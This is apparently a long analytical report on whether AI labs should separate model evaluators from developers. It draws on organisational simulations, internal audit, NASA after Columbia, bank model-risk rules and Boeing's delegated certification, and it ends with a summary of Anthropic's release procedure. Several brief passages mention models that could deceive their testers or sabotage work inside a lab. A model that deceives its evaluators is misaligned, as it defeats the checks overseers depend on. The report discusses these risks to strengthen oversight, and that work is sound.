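A 5% chance means the links change once every 20 periods on average. When Ethiraj and Levinthal doubled the size of the organisation to 60 decisions and raised the chance of change to 20%, about 50 structures remained even with one-way links. Larger organisations need more time to find the right structure, and reorganising is futile if the links change first.

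The links between a lab's developers and evaluators often run both ways. If these links are also strong, the simulation implies that managers may never find the right structure, even if the technology does not change. Weakening the links through a better interface would therefore help more than redrawing the boundaries.

A lab's situation is less extreme than the simulated one in one respect, because a new model usually leaves most of the old tests working. In the simulation, each change rearranges all the links and makes everything the organisation has learned useless. Ethiraj and Levinthal admit that such changes are rare.

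A further experiment suggests that a wrong structure is tolerable. When the links were weak and nothing changed, organisations that kept their random departments still reached an average performance of 0.614 after 100 periods, because each department improved its own decisions. Organisations that could also reorganise did better and improved faster, so reorganising is worthwhile when there is time to benefit from it. If the next model is likely to change the links again within weeks, a lab may do better to keep boundaries that are slightly wrong.

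Reorganising also takes time away from other work. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Michael Hannan, László Pólos and Glenn Carroll give a formal theory of why it can take so long. A change in one unit conflicts with the rules and expectations of the units connected to it. Those units adjust, their adjustments cause conflicts elsewhere, and the reorganisation ends only when the last unit has finished adjusting. It takes longer when it starts in a more central unit. In related work, the same theorists argue that managers who can't see all the connections underestimate the time and cost, and so begin reorganisations they would otherwise have avoided.

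If a lab moves its evaluation department into post-training, the safeguards staff need a new source of test results, and the release committee needs someone new to report to it. Outside testers may have to renegotiate their access. If managers move the department again before these arrangements have settled, people have to adjust to two changes at once. This could easily happen at a company like OpenAI, which has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly.

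The theory is deductive, and the evidence on real organisations is mixed. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite a review by Carroll and Hannan of 15 papers on whether organisations that change are more likely to fail. Eleven papers found that they were, eight found that they were less likely to, and some found both. Carroll and Hannan suggest that changes to an organisation's core threaten its survival while changes at the edges do less harm, but Ethiraj and Levinthal say researchers still have no clear way to tell core changes from peripheral ones.

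### Separating units and reuniting them

A company can change its structure over time. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), Nicolaj Siggelkow and Levinthal simulated firms that need a new set of choices that fit together because their environment has just changed. They compared a firm that makes all its decisions centrally, one with two independent divisions, and one that starts with independent divisions and later reintegrates them. When the decisions affected one another extensively, the firm that separated and later reintegrated performed best in the long term. The more links there were between decisions, the longer the best period of separation tended to be, but separation lowered performance in the short run.

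A related model in Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, shows why this can work. Each firm in the model makes eight yes-or-no decisions, and each decision affects all the others. One firm gives all eight to a single department, another gives four to each of two departments, and a third has two departments for 50 periods and then merges them. All three start with the same random choices. Rivkin and Siggelkow followed them for 200 periods and repeated the exercise with 1,000 different sets of values.

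At first the integrated firm does better than the divided one, whose departments keep damaging each other's results. But after a while the integrated firm stops changing, because no single change would improve its overall performance. The divided firm keeps changing, since each department will make a change that helps itself even if the firm suffers. It therefore tries combinations that the integrated firm would reject, and eventually overtakes it. The third firm does best, because it searches widely while divided and, after merging its departments, can make the remaining improvements that neither department had a reason to make alone.

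This is compatible with the finding that teams with interdependent decisions shouldn't work apart. In both models, separate teams disturb each other. A moderate amount of disturbance helps a firm abandon a poor design, but too much prevents it from keeping a good one. The successful firm here had only two departments and merged them after 50 periods, while the worst firm in the earlier simulation had 30 teams and kept them separate.

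Rivkin and Siggelkow illustrate the result with the American brokerage Charles Schwab. In 1995 Schwab set up a separate online business called e.schwab, in its own building and responsible for its own profits. The new unit introduced flat prices and a purely electronic service. But two sets of prices under one name confused customers, and the separate computer systems made it hard for staff to see a customer's full records. In 1998 Schwab merged the two businesses and offered flat commissions to everyone. Rivkin and Siggelkow's model shows that the separation could have been a good way to find the final arrangement, though they accept that it may have been a mistake.

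Vanguard, a large mutual fund company, never separated its internet business. It already sold directly to customers and informed them by mail, so it had less to change. Firms in the model that start close to the best set of choices also do better if they stay integrated. Separation brings no lasting advantage if the decisions don't affect each other. The two companies fit the model well, but Rivkin and Siggelkow picked them to illustrate it, so they can't test it.

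A lab that doesn't yet know how to measure a danger such as AI self-improvement could apply this idea by letting a separate team invent tests without having to fit them into the release process, then bringing the methods into ordinary evaluation once they work. In these organisational models, however, the gain comes from trying a wider range of choices. They don't show that evaluators judge an AI model more fairly when they work apart from its developers, so they can't justify permanent separation on that ground.

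Timing is also a problem, because in both models the firm has a long period without further change in which to make up for the early setbacks of separation. If each new flagship changes the problem before the lab has reintegrated its teams, the lab may go through those setbacks every time and never reach the benefit.

Rivkin and Siggelkow also tested deliberate overlap between departments. They gave a firm two groups of four decisions, with no links between the groups. The firm did better when each department handled part of both groups, rather than one whole group, and a chief executive chose the best combination for the firm from each department's two preferred options. The overlap unsettled each department's choices and kept it looking for better ones, while the chief executive blocked changes that would have hurt the firm. Without the chief executive, the same overlap gave the worst result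 of all the arrangements they compared. Their real-world example is Toyota, which keeps its functional departments and relies on senior chief engineers to integrate the design of a car.

### Who has the authority to decide

So overlapping duties between developers and evaluators may be productive if someone above both teams can settle their disputes. A lab could also have each evaluator answer to two managers. Levinthal and Workiewicz (2018), in *When Two Bosses Are Better Than One*, used another simulation to compare subordinates who have one boss, several bosses, or no direct boss. They varied how complex the firm's problem was and how nearly it could be divided into independent parts. They assume that managers don't need every detail of a subordinate's work, because the work of different subordinates interacts mainly through a few summary measures. As the title indicates, they see a place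 for the second boss, although they note that empirical studies of such structures conflict.

In a lab, a biology evaluator might report both to the head of biology testing and to the manager of a particular model. The head of testing would care whether the tests were sound, while the model's manager would care whether the results arrived before launch. The evaluator would know about both concerns early enough to plan for them. But the two managers may give opposite instructions two weeks before a release. A simulation of how well a firm adapts is little help in predicting which manager the evaluator will be more afraid to disappoint.

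*Speed and Search*, a 2005 simulation by Siggelkow and Rivkin, treats rapid change and complexity as separate difficulties. A firm has to improve quickly when conditions change often, and search widely when its decisions affect each other in complicated ways. AI labs have to do both. Siggelkow and Rivkin found that the effect of an organisational design often depended on department heads' powers, such as withholding information about their options, controlling the agenda, vetoing proposals or acting alone. Adding capacity at the bottom of a firm could therefore slow it down and narrow its search. Doubling the number of testers may not give a release committee more information if department heads decide what the committee sees.

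Many companies have tried to become faster by removing layers of management. *The Dual Challenge* (2022) describes these "agile" and "flat" designs as a response to problems in which companies can't separate searching for a solution from coordinating people. It also notes that companies implement these designs in very different ways.

*Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows with an economic model that a centralised firm can adapt better than a decentralised one, even to local information, and even when local managers know more and have almost no conflict of interest with the centre. The usual argument for decentralisation, that the people closest to a problem can respond to it fastest, therefore doesn't always hold. Stronger competition makes adapting more important, so it can favour centralisation. If a cybersecurity evaluator finds a fault just before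 a release, the repair may alter the model's other behaviour and delay a second model that needs the same staff. A central release office can consider these effects together, even though the evaluator understands the fault better.

### A study of six computer firms

Nearly all the results in this section so far come from simulations or formal models. These let researchers change one thing at a time, but they leave out managers' fatigue, hidden mistakes and worries about bonuses. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, compared how six real firms in the computer industry developed several products at once, and looked for practices that the more successful firms shared.

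The successful firms fixed responsibilities and priorities, gave people a lot of freedom over the design, and had them communicate extensively while the work was under way. Brown and Eisenhardt call these arrangements "semistructures", which lie between rigid and chaotic. They resemble the partial mirroring that Colfer and Baldwin favour for fast-changing industries, because people know who is responsible for what but also talk to people outside their own unit.

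These firms also explored the future at low cost by launching experimental products, consulting futurists and forming alliances with other companies. This worked better than either detailed planning or waiting to react. An evaluation team might do something similar by building a rough test for a danger that no current model poses, so that it has something to work from when a model does.

Finally, the successful firms moved from one project to the next at regular intervals. Brown and Eisenhardt call this time-paced change, because the calendar sets the date of the next step, rather than an event such as a competitor's launch. When people know the schedule, they can finish one project and prepare for the next without negotiating each transition from the beginning.

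The leading labs release often but not regularly. In 2026 the gaps between Anthropic's flagship releases ranged from 12 to 84 days, and OpenAI's from 28 to 77. Their evaluators have to work quickly without the predictable schedule that seems to have helped the computer firms.

Six firms are too few to show that these practices caused the success, and a profitable company may find it easier to give people freedom and keep to a schedule. Still, short product cycles and overlapping projects make computer firms a closer match for AI labs than most companies that organisation theorists have studied. The greater difficulty is that a computer firm succeeds when its products reach the market and sell, whereas a lab's evaluators may do their job best by stopping a product. A structure that suits rapid development could still be bad at stopping products.

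### An illustration: the outdated interface

The pace of releases affects how much of the time the interface between developers and evaluators is out of date. Suppose that after each new model arrives, the evaluators need 14 days (an invented figure) to rebuild the interface by adapting the test software, learning what the developers changed, and agreeing again on access and report formats. If *R* is the rebuilding time and *T* is the time between models, the interface is out of date for a fraction *R*/*T* of the time, provided *T* is at least *R*.

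| Days between models | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|
| 180 | 8% |
| 52 | 27% |
| 19 | 74% |
| 14 or fewer | 100% |

OpenAI released a flagship model about every 52 days on average from February to early September 2026, and a model every 19 days in the autumn, counting smaller models. Evaluators who need 14 days to rebuild the interface for each model would spend about 28 days a year on it at the slowest pace in the table and 98 days at the 52-day pace. With a new model every 52 days, they would have to rebuild the interface in four days to bring this work back to 8% of their time.

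The calculation assumes that:

- models arrive at regular intervals;
- every model makes the old interface useless, and rebuilding always takes 14 days;
- rebuilding starts only when the model arrives;
- the evaluators work on one model at a time, and start again if another arrives before they have finished.

Irregular release dates make little difference to the total time the interface is out of date. With the actual gaps between Anthropic's flagships, it would have been out of date about 25% of the time, the same as with the average gap. But releases close together can make a single out-of-date period longer. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 came out 12 days apart, so the interface would have been out of date for 26 days in a row. If models arrived completely at random, 52 days apart on average, the share would be 1 − e^(−14/52), or 24%. This is slightly lower than the 27% for evenly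 spaced releases because some rebuilding periods would overlap.

The assumption that old interfaces are useless matters more. They rarely are, and a model that differs only slightly from the last one may need two days of adjustment. If the evaluators can work at half their normal speed while they rebuild the interface, the loss at 52 days falls from 27% to about 13%. But a model that changes the links between risks, in Henderson and Clark's sense, could take much longer than 14 days, especially if the evaluators don't notice at first that anything is missing.

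Developers can also break the third assumption by announcing changes in advance. If the evaluators do 10 of the 14 days of work before the model arrives, the interface is out of date for only 4 days. But advance notice requires regular contact between the teams, which brings back some of the integration that a stable interface was supposed to replace.

A lab could instead change the interface on a fixed schedule, like the computer firms. With one revision every 90 days, the share would be 16% however many models arrived. But the developers would have to fit every model that arrived between revisions to the existing formats and access rules, and they may refuse if this delays a launch.

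If the evaluators must test every model, the work forms a queue. When each model requires 14 days of rebuilding and a new one arrives every 12 days, the backlog grows by two days with each model, and the team never catches up unless it hires more people or skips a model.

The share of the year spent with an outdated interface can also understate the problem, because the outdated days come just after a model arrives, when the evaluators are supposed to be testing it. If they have 28 days between receiving a model and the release decision, the interface is outdated for half of that time, whether the next model is due in 52 days or 180.

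## What it means for evaluators to be separate from developers

The evaluators in that calculation lose time because they are in a different team from the people who change the model. Separation, in the broad sense, is any division between evaluators and developers. Independence is the evaluators' ability to reach, report and act on a finding that the developers would not welcome. A lab can separate its evaluators in several ways and still leave them with little independence, because dividing the tasks does not settle who sets the evaluators' pay, who provides their computing power, or whether anyone has to act on what they find.

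### Six kinds of separation

| What the lab separates | Question that shows whether it has done so |
|---|---|
| Task | Do the people who test a model also train it? |
| Reporting line | Does the evaluators' manager also answer for the launch? |
| Budget and computing power | Can a development manager cut the evaluators' money, staff or chips? |
| Pay and promotion | Do evaluators earn more, or rise faster, if the model ships on time? |
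| Information | Who can see the training records, and who can see the test questions? |
| Authority to stop a release | Can the lab release the model over the evaluators' objection? |

Separate evaluators need their own computing power as well as their own money, because they may have to run a model thousands of times. A development manager who lends them chips can cut a test short by asking for the chips back.

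Restricting information is the one kind of separation that can reduce protection, because evaluators need to know what the developers changed. Hiding the test questions from developers helps, however, because developers who know the questions may train the model to answer them, even without meaning to. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, mentions "assurance evaluations", in which a separate team tests a model before deployment with prompts that the developers cannot see. But developers find it harder to repair a fault if they can't see the question that exposed it, and once the evaluators show them the question, it is no longer secret.

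Four invented cases show how the six can come apart:

| | Task | Reporting line | Budget and computing | Pay | Sees training records | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory department | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate | Yes | No |
| Signatory in post-training | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Yes | Yes |
| Department on borrowed chips | Separate | Separate | Shared | Separate | Yes | Yes |
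| Outside reviewer | Separate | Separate | Separate | Partly separate | No | No |

The advisory department lacks only a veto. It can write a frank report, but the release committee can still release the model. The signatory is a biology tester in the post-training team, and the lab's rules forbid a release without her signature. She has more formal power than the advisory department, but to use it she would have to oppose the manager who decides on her promotion.

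The department that borrows its chips also has a veto. But if it has to return them before its tests are complete, it has no result to support an objection, and a lab is unlikely to delay a flagship model because of an unfinished test.

An outside reviewer works for another company but depends on the lab for access, and perhaps for the next contract. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of limited access. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed set of assumptions, and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly.

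Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also appoint methodology reviewers, who question the assessment team's methods and conclusions. The Forum also describes separating the people who assess a model from those who make the final decision, so that technical experts can consider safety more freely, without being directly subject to project pressures. The decision-makers have the authority to stop a deployment or a training run, weigh the company's competing priorities, and formally accept whatever risk remains.

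Like the advisory department, this arrangement protects evaluators from pressure partly by giving the decision to someone else, who then faces the pressure. The Forum thinks a named decision-maker is better than spreading responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable. But a decision-maker whose job includes balancing safety against other priorities can overrule a sound finding without breaking any rules. Giving evaluators their own department therefore doesn't settle whether they should hold a veto.

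### The argument for separation

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Developers gain from a favourable test result.
2. Tests leave enough room for judgement for that gain to affect the conclusion.
3. A different reporting line reduces the bias.
4. The separate team still has the knowledge to find a danger and the power to get the lab to act on it.

**Developers gain from a favourable result.** Schuett argues that researchers and engineers have strong incentives to develop and deploy models quickly, and may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Finance offers some evidence that such incentives matter. According to the Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), pay that rewarded risk-taking contributed to the financial crisis that began in 2007.

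One objection is that evaluators often own shares in the lab, which gives them the same incentive as developers to avoid delaying a launch. Suppose an evaluator and a developer each hold shares worth $1 million, and a delayed launch lowers the lab's value by 2%. Each loses $20,000 on paper. The developer also loses the credit for launching on time, but the evaluator would still lose $20,000 if she moved to another department.

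Owning shares can also make people more careful. Schuett recalls that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, or $100 billion, after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. An evaluator with Alphabet shares had a financial reason to catch those mistakes. She would have had less reason to worry about a danger that took years to appear, or that harmed people who owned no shares. A lab could pay its evaluators in cash, or make them wait longer before selling their shares, but it might then lose good evaluators to the development teams. Shared equity is a reason to separate evaluators' pay as well as their reporting line, rather than changing the reporting line alone.

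Testing requires judgement about which abilities to test and how much a laboratory result reveals about use in the real world. Schuett notes that most evaluations look only at behaviour, which would make them unreliable if a model could deceive its testers. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is no agreed method for turning even a realistic simulated attack into an estimate of real risk. A reassuring result may also come from a weak experiment, such as one with too few participants to detect an effect.

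A lab could try to remove the need for judgement during testing instead of moving evaluators to a separate team. Some developers register their research questions, scoring rules and statistical analysis before testing begins, which makes it harder to go looking for a convenient result. This would help an integrated team as much as a separate one. But the Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it, so sticking to the plan can be a mistake. Somebody must then decide whether a change to the plan corrects a flaw or avoids bad news, and registration makes that decision visible but doesn't settle who should make it.

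A different reporting line reduces the bias. If someone else sets an evaluator's pay and assigns her next project, the manager responsible for the launch date has fewer ways to punish an unwelcome finding. Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence people who are supposed to be independent of them. The two reporting lines also usually meet at the chief executive, who can press both departments for an early launch.

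Defenders of separation can answer that evaluators who report to the board do not answer to the same executive as developers. Formal separation also makes interference easier to notice, because a development manager who wants a softer report has to ask another department and may leave a record. The empirical support comes mostly from ordinary companies. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit, a function that reports to the board, with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Internal audit may not be the cause, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. The studies also concern auditors who check a company's procedures, which differs from testing whether a neural network can help to make a weapon.

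**The separate team still has the knowledge and power to act.** Integrationists' strongest objection is to this premise. Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, often takes several rounds of improvement, and the people who trained the model may be the best at it. Without their help, a separate team can report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

Evaluators can use developers' help and still be separate from them if the lab lends developers to the evaluators. The developers can suggest prompts and build tools, while the evaluators choose the test, keep its questions secret and write the conclusion. Development managers have to give up valuable staff just before a launch, so this arrangement works only if someone senior insists on it.

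Findings can also arrive too late. The Frontier Model Forum says comparisons with older models take days. Tests for skills whose absence would otherwise hold back an attacker take a few days to a couple of weeks after the evaluators receive the model, and longer if they find something worrying. These tests can fit into an eight-week gap between flagship models, but an expert consultation or a full simulated attack may not. The Forum suggests running the most expensive human studies periodically instead of for every model, and installing safeguards early enough to cover a range of possible results. Both measures save time, but they also mean that the lab releases some models based on inferences from earlier ones.

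### What separation gains and loses

The premises form a chain, so a rough model can show how improving one link may do more harm than good. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. Let *e* be the chance that the evaluators draw it out, *c* the chance that they then report it candidly, and *a* the chance that the lab then acts on the report in time. The chance that the lab deals with the danger is *e* × *c* × *a*. The figures below are invented.

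| Arrangement | *e* | *c* | *a* | Chance that the lab acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated team | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Separate team without developers' help | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 46% |
| Separate team with developers' help | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 65% |
| The same team, reporting late | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 32% |

If *a* is the same for both teams, separation helps as long as *e* × *c* is higher for the separate team than for the integrated one. With these numbers, the separate team's *e* can drop from 0.90 to about 0.66 before that team does worse than the integrated one. But the harm from being late can outweigh the whole gain in candour.

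The model leaves out false alarms, so a team that called every release dangerous would score very well, even though the lab would soon stop listening to it, which would lower *a*. The model also treats a single team as the only protection. If an integrated team and a separate team both tested a release, together they would miss fewer dangers than either alone, but more than multiplying their chances of missing a danger would suggest, because they might use the same flawed test.

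A lab could estimate some of the effects of separation by giving the same checkpoint to a separate evaluation team and one integrated with developers. If the separate team got lower scores, it would probably be worse at eliciting the model's capabilities. If the scores were similar but the integrated team consistently described them as less worrying, that would suggest bias. The comparison would be most informative if neither team knew the other's results.

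### The argument for integration

One argument for integrating evaluation with development is that people who build something dangerous should be responsible for making it safe. Developers who know that another department will look for dangers may look less carefully themselves, and treat safety as a test to pass at the end of the project.

A model may also become dangerous before anyone considers releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model able to act on its own, deceive its testers or help a sophisticated thief could cause harm while still in the lab. Evaluators who wait for a release candidate test too late to catch those risks. Testing during training requires regular contact with developers, and the Forum describes research and assessment teams working together to predict which training runs will produce a jump in ability. Some developers have started to build dashboards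 that both teams can watch. Earlier testing can also give the lab time to plan safeguards, and may reduce the total amount of testing it needs.

Integration may also make findings more persuasive. A developer is more likely to accept criticism from a colleague who understands the model and has helped to fix it before. Schuett notes an apparent divide between product and safety teams at some labs, which makes trust and cooperation harder. Separating evaluators from developers could deepen that divide. OpenAI has given its own reasons for integrating its safety teams.

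However, a tester who helps fix a model eventually has to evaluate her own fix. She may also come to share her colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are realistic, and even people acting in good faith can't correct an assumption they don't notice. Integrated teams, too, can end up with nobody taking responsibility for safety when every member has a more urgent task.

Many of these arguments concern different stages of the work. Early, frequent testing is meant to improve the model, so it helps if testers work closely with developers. Separation is more useful at the end, when someone has to judge whether the model has improved enough to release. A lab can have developers test throughout training and still ask other people to examine the release candidate. Doing both takes more resources than choosing one arrangement, and both groups will compete for the same chips and the same few specialists.

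### Three lines and internal audit

Companies in finance and elsewhere have a standard way of combining close and distant checks, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. As Schuett describes it, the first line provides the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line supports the first with specialist knowledge, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which takes no direct part in core operations and tells the board of directors whether the other arrangements work.

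In a lab, the post-training team would be in the first line and the evaluation department in the second. An internal auditor would ask why the lab chose its biology tests, whether the evaluators had enough time, and whether anyone changed the conclusion after talking to the product manager. She would not normally repeat the tests herself.

The board needs this because its outside members work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's example, a chief risk officer reports the current level of risk to the board. A chief audit executive, who answers to the board and not to management, then tells the board how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out that the method behind it is flawed.

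Schuett suggests that auditors in an AI company could sit in on discussions of evaluation results and challenge biased readings. They could also use an initial set of test results to predict later ones, which would help decision-makers judge how far such results generalise. By attending meetings and interviewing staff, they could see whether people take the company's safety framework seriously or treat it as a formality. An engineer who feared dismissal for raising a concern could take it to the auditors, who could pass it to the board without making sensitive details public.

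Schuett acknowledges that auditing has drawbacks. Auditors irritate busy people and slow decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit would probably have found flaws that added weeks or months. When a lab releases a flagship model every eight weeks, a delay of that length could last until the next release is due. Management can also capture the auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. A board that receives many uncoordinated reports may suffer from "assurance fatigue", so adding another checker doesn't always add protection.

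Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues took up the practical question of how to set one up, and distinguish three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and refusals work | Quickly | High |
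| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of model files, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, who can object, whether the lab follows its safety framework | Slowly | Low |

Gomez and colleagues think model-level audits give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but these audits need scarce specialists, who may have to repeat them whenever the model or the attacks on it change. Governance audits cost less and their findings last longer, but they can give a false sense of security. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had written policies for handling security incidents and a register of its risks, yet it did not fix known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report.

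The choice of auditors involves a similar compromise. A lab's own employees know its systems and can review secret material without it leaving the lab. But outsiders may doubt that the lab can audit itself impartially, and auditors who came from the safety teams might have to audit controls they had designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before they do so. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it has to learn how the lab works and handle highly sensitive information, and it may want to avoid offending a client that also buys its advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the lab who brings in outside specialists, although this makes it harder to keep clear who is responsible for what. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then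 combined in-house and outside auditors, and by 2024 had brought most of the work in-house.

The hardest problem is keeping up with model releases. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit would cover three of them. At the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, it would cover six. More frequent full audits would take staff away from the safety work the auditors are meant to check. Even a quick, limited review takes six to eight weeks, which is about the time between flagship releases at the 2026 pace.

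An internal audit is therefore badly suited to approving individual releases. It could still reveal problems that no single release decision would show, such as evaluators receiving the last four models too late to finish their work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign should assign responsibility for this type of assurance, but can decide how to organise it. Neither paper tests an audit function in a working lab, so the expected benefits rest on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

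### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. It recommended much more than a separate department for safety engineers.

The Board wanted an independent Technical Engineering Authority to set technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", Board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report for *FlightGlobal*. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

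NASA's history explains the attention to money. In the early 1960s the agency had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, but the human space flight programme paid for it. By 1963 the office was no longer on the organisation charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. For the next few years, contractors and project offices ran their own loosely connected safety programmes.

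One lesson for labs is that it matters who decides what counts as an anomaly. If developers can classify a strange result as a fault in the test software, an evaluator with a veto may never get the chance to use it. The Board also asked NASA to reorganise the office that integrated the parts of the shuttle programme, and to keep a flight schedule that matched its resources. It therefore recommended separating authority further while integrating technical work more closely, and did not expect either change to make up for an unrealistic schedule.

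The comparison with the Shuttle is weakest on standards. Shuttle engineers had written requirements for physical parts, so an exception was easy to recognise. AI labs have far fewer agreed standards to grant exceptions from. They also have rivals that may release a model the following week.

A more recent flight shows the risk of relying on organisational structure. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight, and problems with the capsule kept them there for about nine months. Nobody was injured, but NASA (2026) later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, because of what could have happened. The investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. The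 Space Review reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership.

Roberto (2026), who has studied how organisations play down ambiguous threats, points to a passage in NASA's investigation about a "posture of risk acceptance". Leaders of the NASA programme and of Boeing communicated this attitude, and it divided their joint team. The findings show that, two decades after the Columbia recommendations, leaders could still influence how much risk a large technical team was willing to accept. But the findings are about leaders and culture, so they don't show that the technical authority itself failed.

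### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay. A bank can lose a great deal of money if a model is faulty, so American regulators ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. In 2011 the Federal Reserve said that this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Evaluators at AI labs need the same three things, and their position on an organisation chart does not guarantee any of them.

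In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. But it puts the quality of the review above the structure of the risk department. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* relays advice that outside reviewers can be acceptable if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's developers.

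This gives some support for integration, but not for ignoring conflicts of interest. The Federal Reserve still tells banks to define responsibilities clearly where developers and validators have different incentives. Validation normally comes before a bank first uses a model. In urgent cases, the bank may use the model earlier if it considers the limitations, tells the people affected, and adds suitable controls, such as limits on use. An AI lab that releases a model before its evaluators have finished could similarly restrict access until the results arrive.

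The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds of system that frontier labs make. In July the regulators were still planning to request information about those systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

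Banks can also check their reviewers' conclusions more easily than AI labs can, by comparing a model's forecasts with what borrowers later did. If a lab's evaluators conclude that a model can't help a terrorist, nobody wants to wait for an attack to show that they were wrong. With less feedback, labs find it harder to tell a rigorous reviewer from an agreeable one, so they have more reason than banks to care about organisational structure.

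### Delegated certification at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out part of its certification work. They know the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, and the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything itself. When these employees approve a design, they act for the FAA, but the manufacturer still pays them.

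The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving faulty sensor readings. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know by how much. In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had several times failed to alert the agency to potential safety problems. It also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

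Like the signatory in post-training, these employees had formal authority and knew the product well, but their careers depended on the company that made it. The FAA's own experts did not work for Boeing, but FAA managers could still overrule them. The late change to MCAS was similar to a lab testing one checkpoint and then releasing a different one.

But the FAA has a legal power that a lab's evaluators lack. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it, and the Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf get their authority from that rule. A lab's evaluators usually have only the authority that the company gives them, and the company can take it back. In December 2020, Congress strengthened the position of Boeing's certifiers by passing a law that required the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and made it unlawful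 for their supervisors to interfere with it.

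## How the main labs divide testing, red-teaming and release decisions

Labs usually set out how much authority their evaluators have in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework is detailed enough to trace a finding from the person who makes it to the board of directors. OpenAI's outlines a similar chain. There is much less evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. All these documents are the companies' own accounts of how they intend to work, so they are better evidence of who holds a formal power than of how anyone uses it.

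### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main product is the Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, in four steps:

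1. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Anthropic collects criticism from other staff, who look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for developing or deploying models can go ahead.
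4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body that works to hold the company to its mission.

The board and the Trust therefore hear about an ordinary decision after the executives have made it. But the report comes with the criticism attached, so executives who follow the procedure can overrule an evaluator but can't hide her objection from the board.

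Anthropic doesn't specify which department the experts belong to, or whether any of them also train models. The experts have a lot of freedom in choosing tests. Since October 2024 the company has asked them to argue that a model is far enough from a dangerous capability, instead of reporting results on tests fixed in advance. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The change lets the experts drop a test that has become useless, but makes it harder for the board to notice if they replace a hard test with an easy one.

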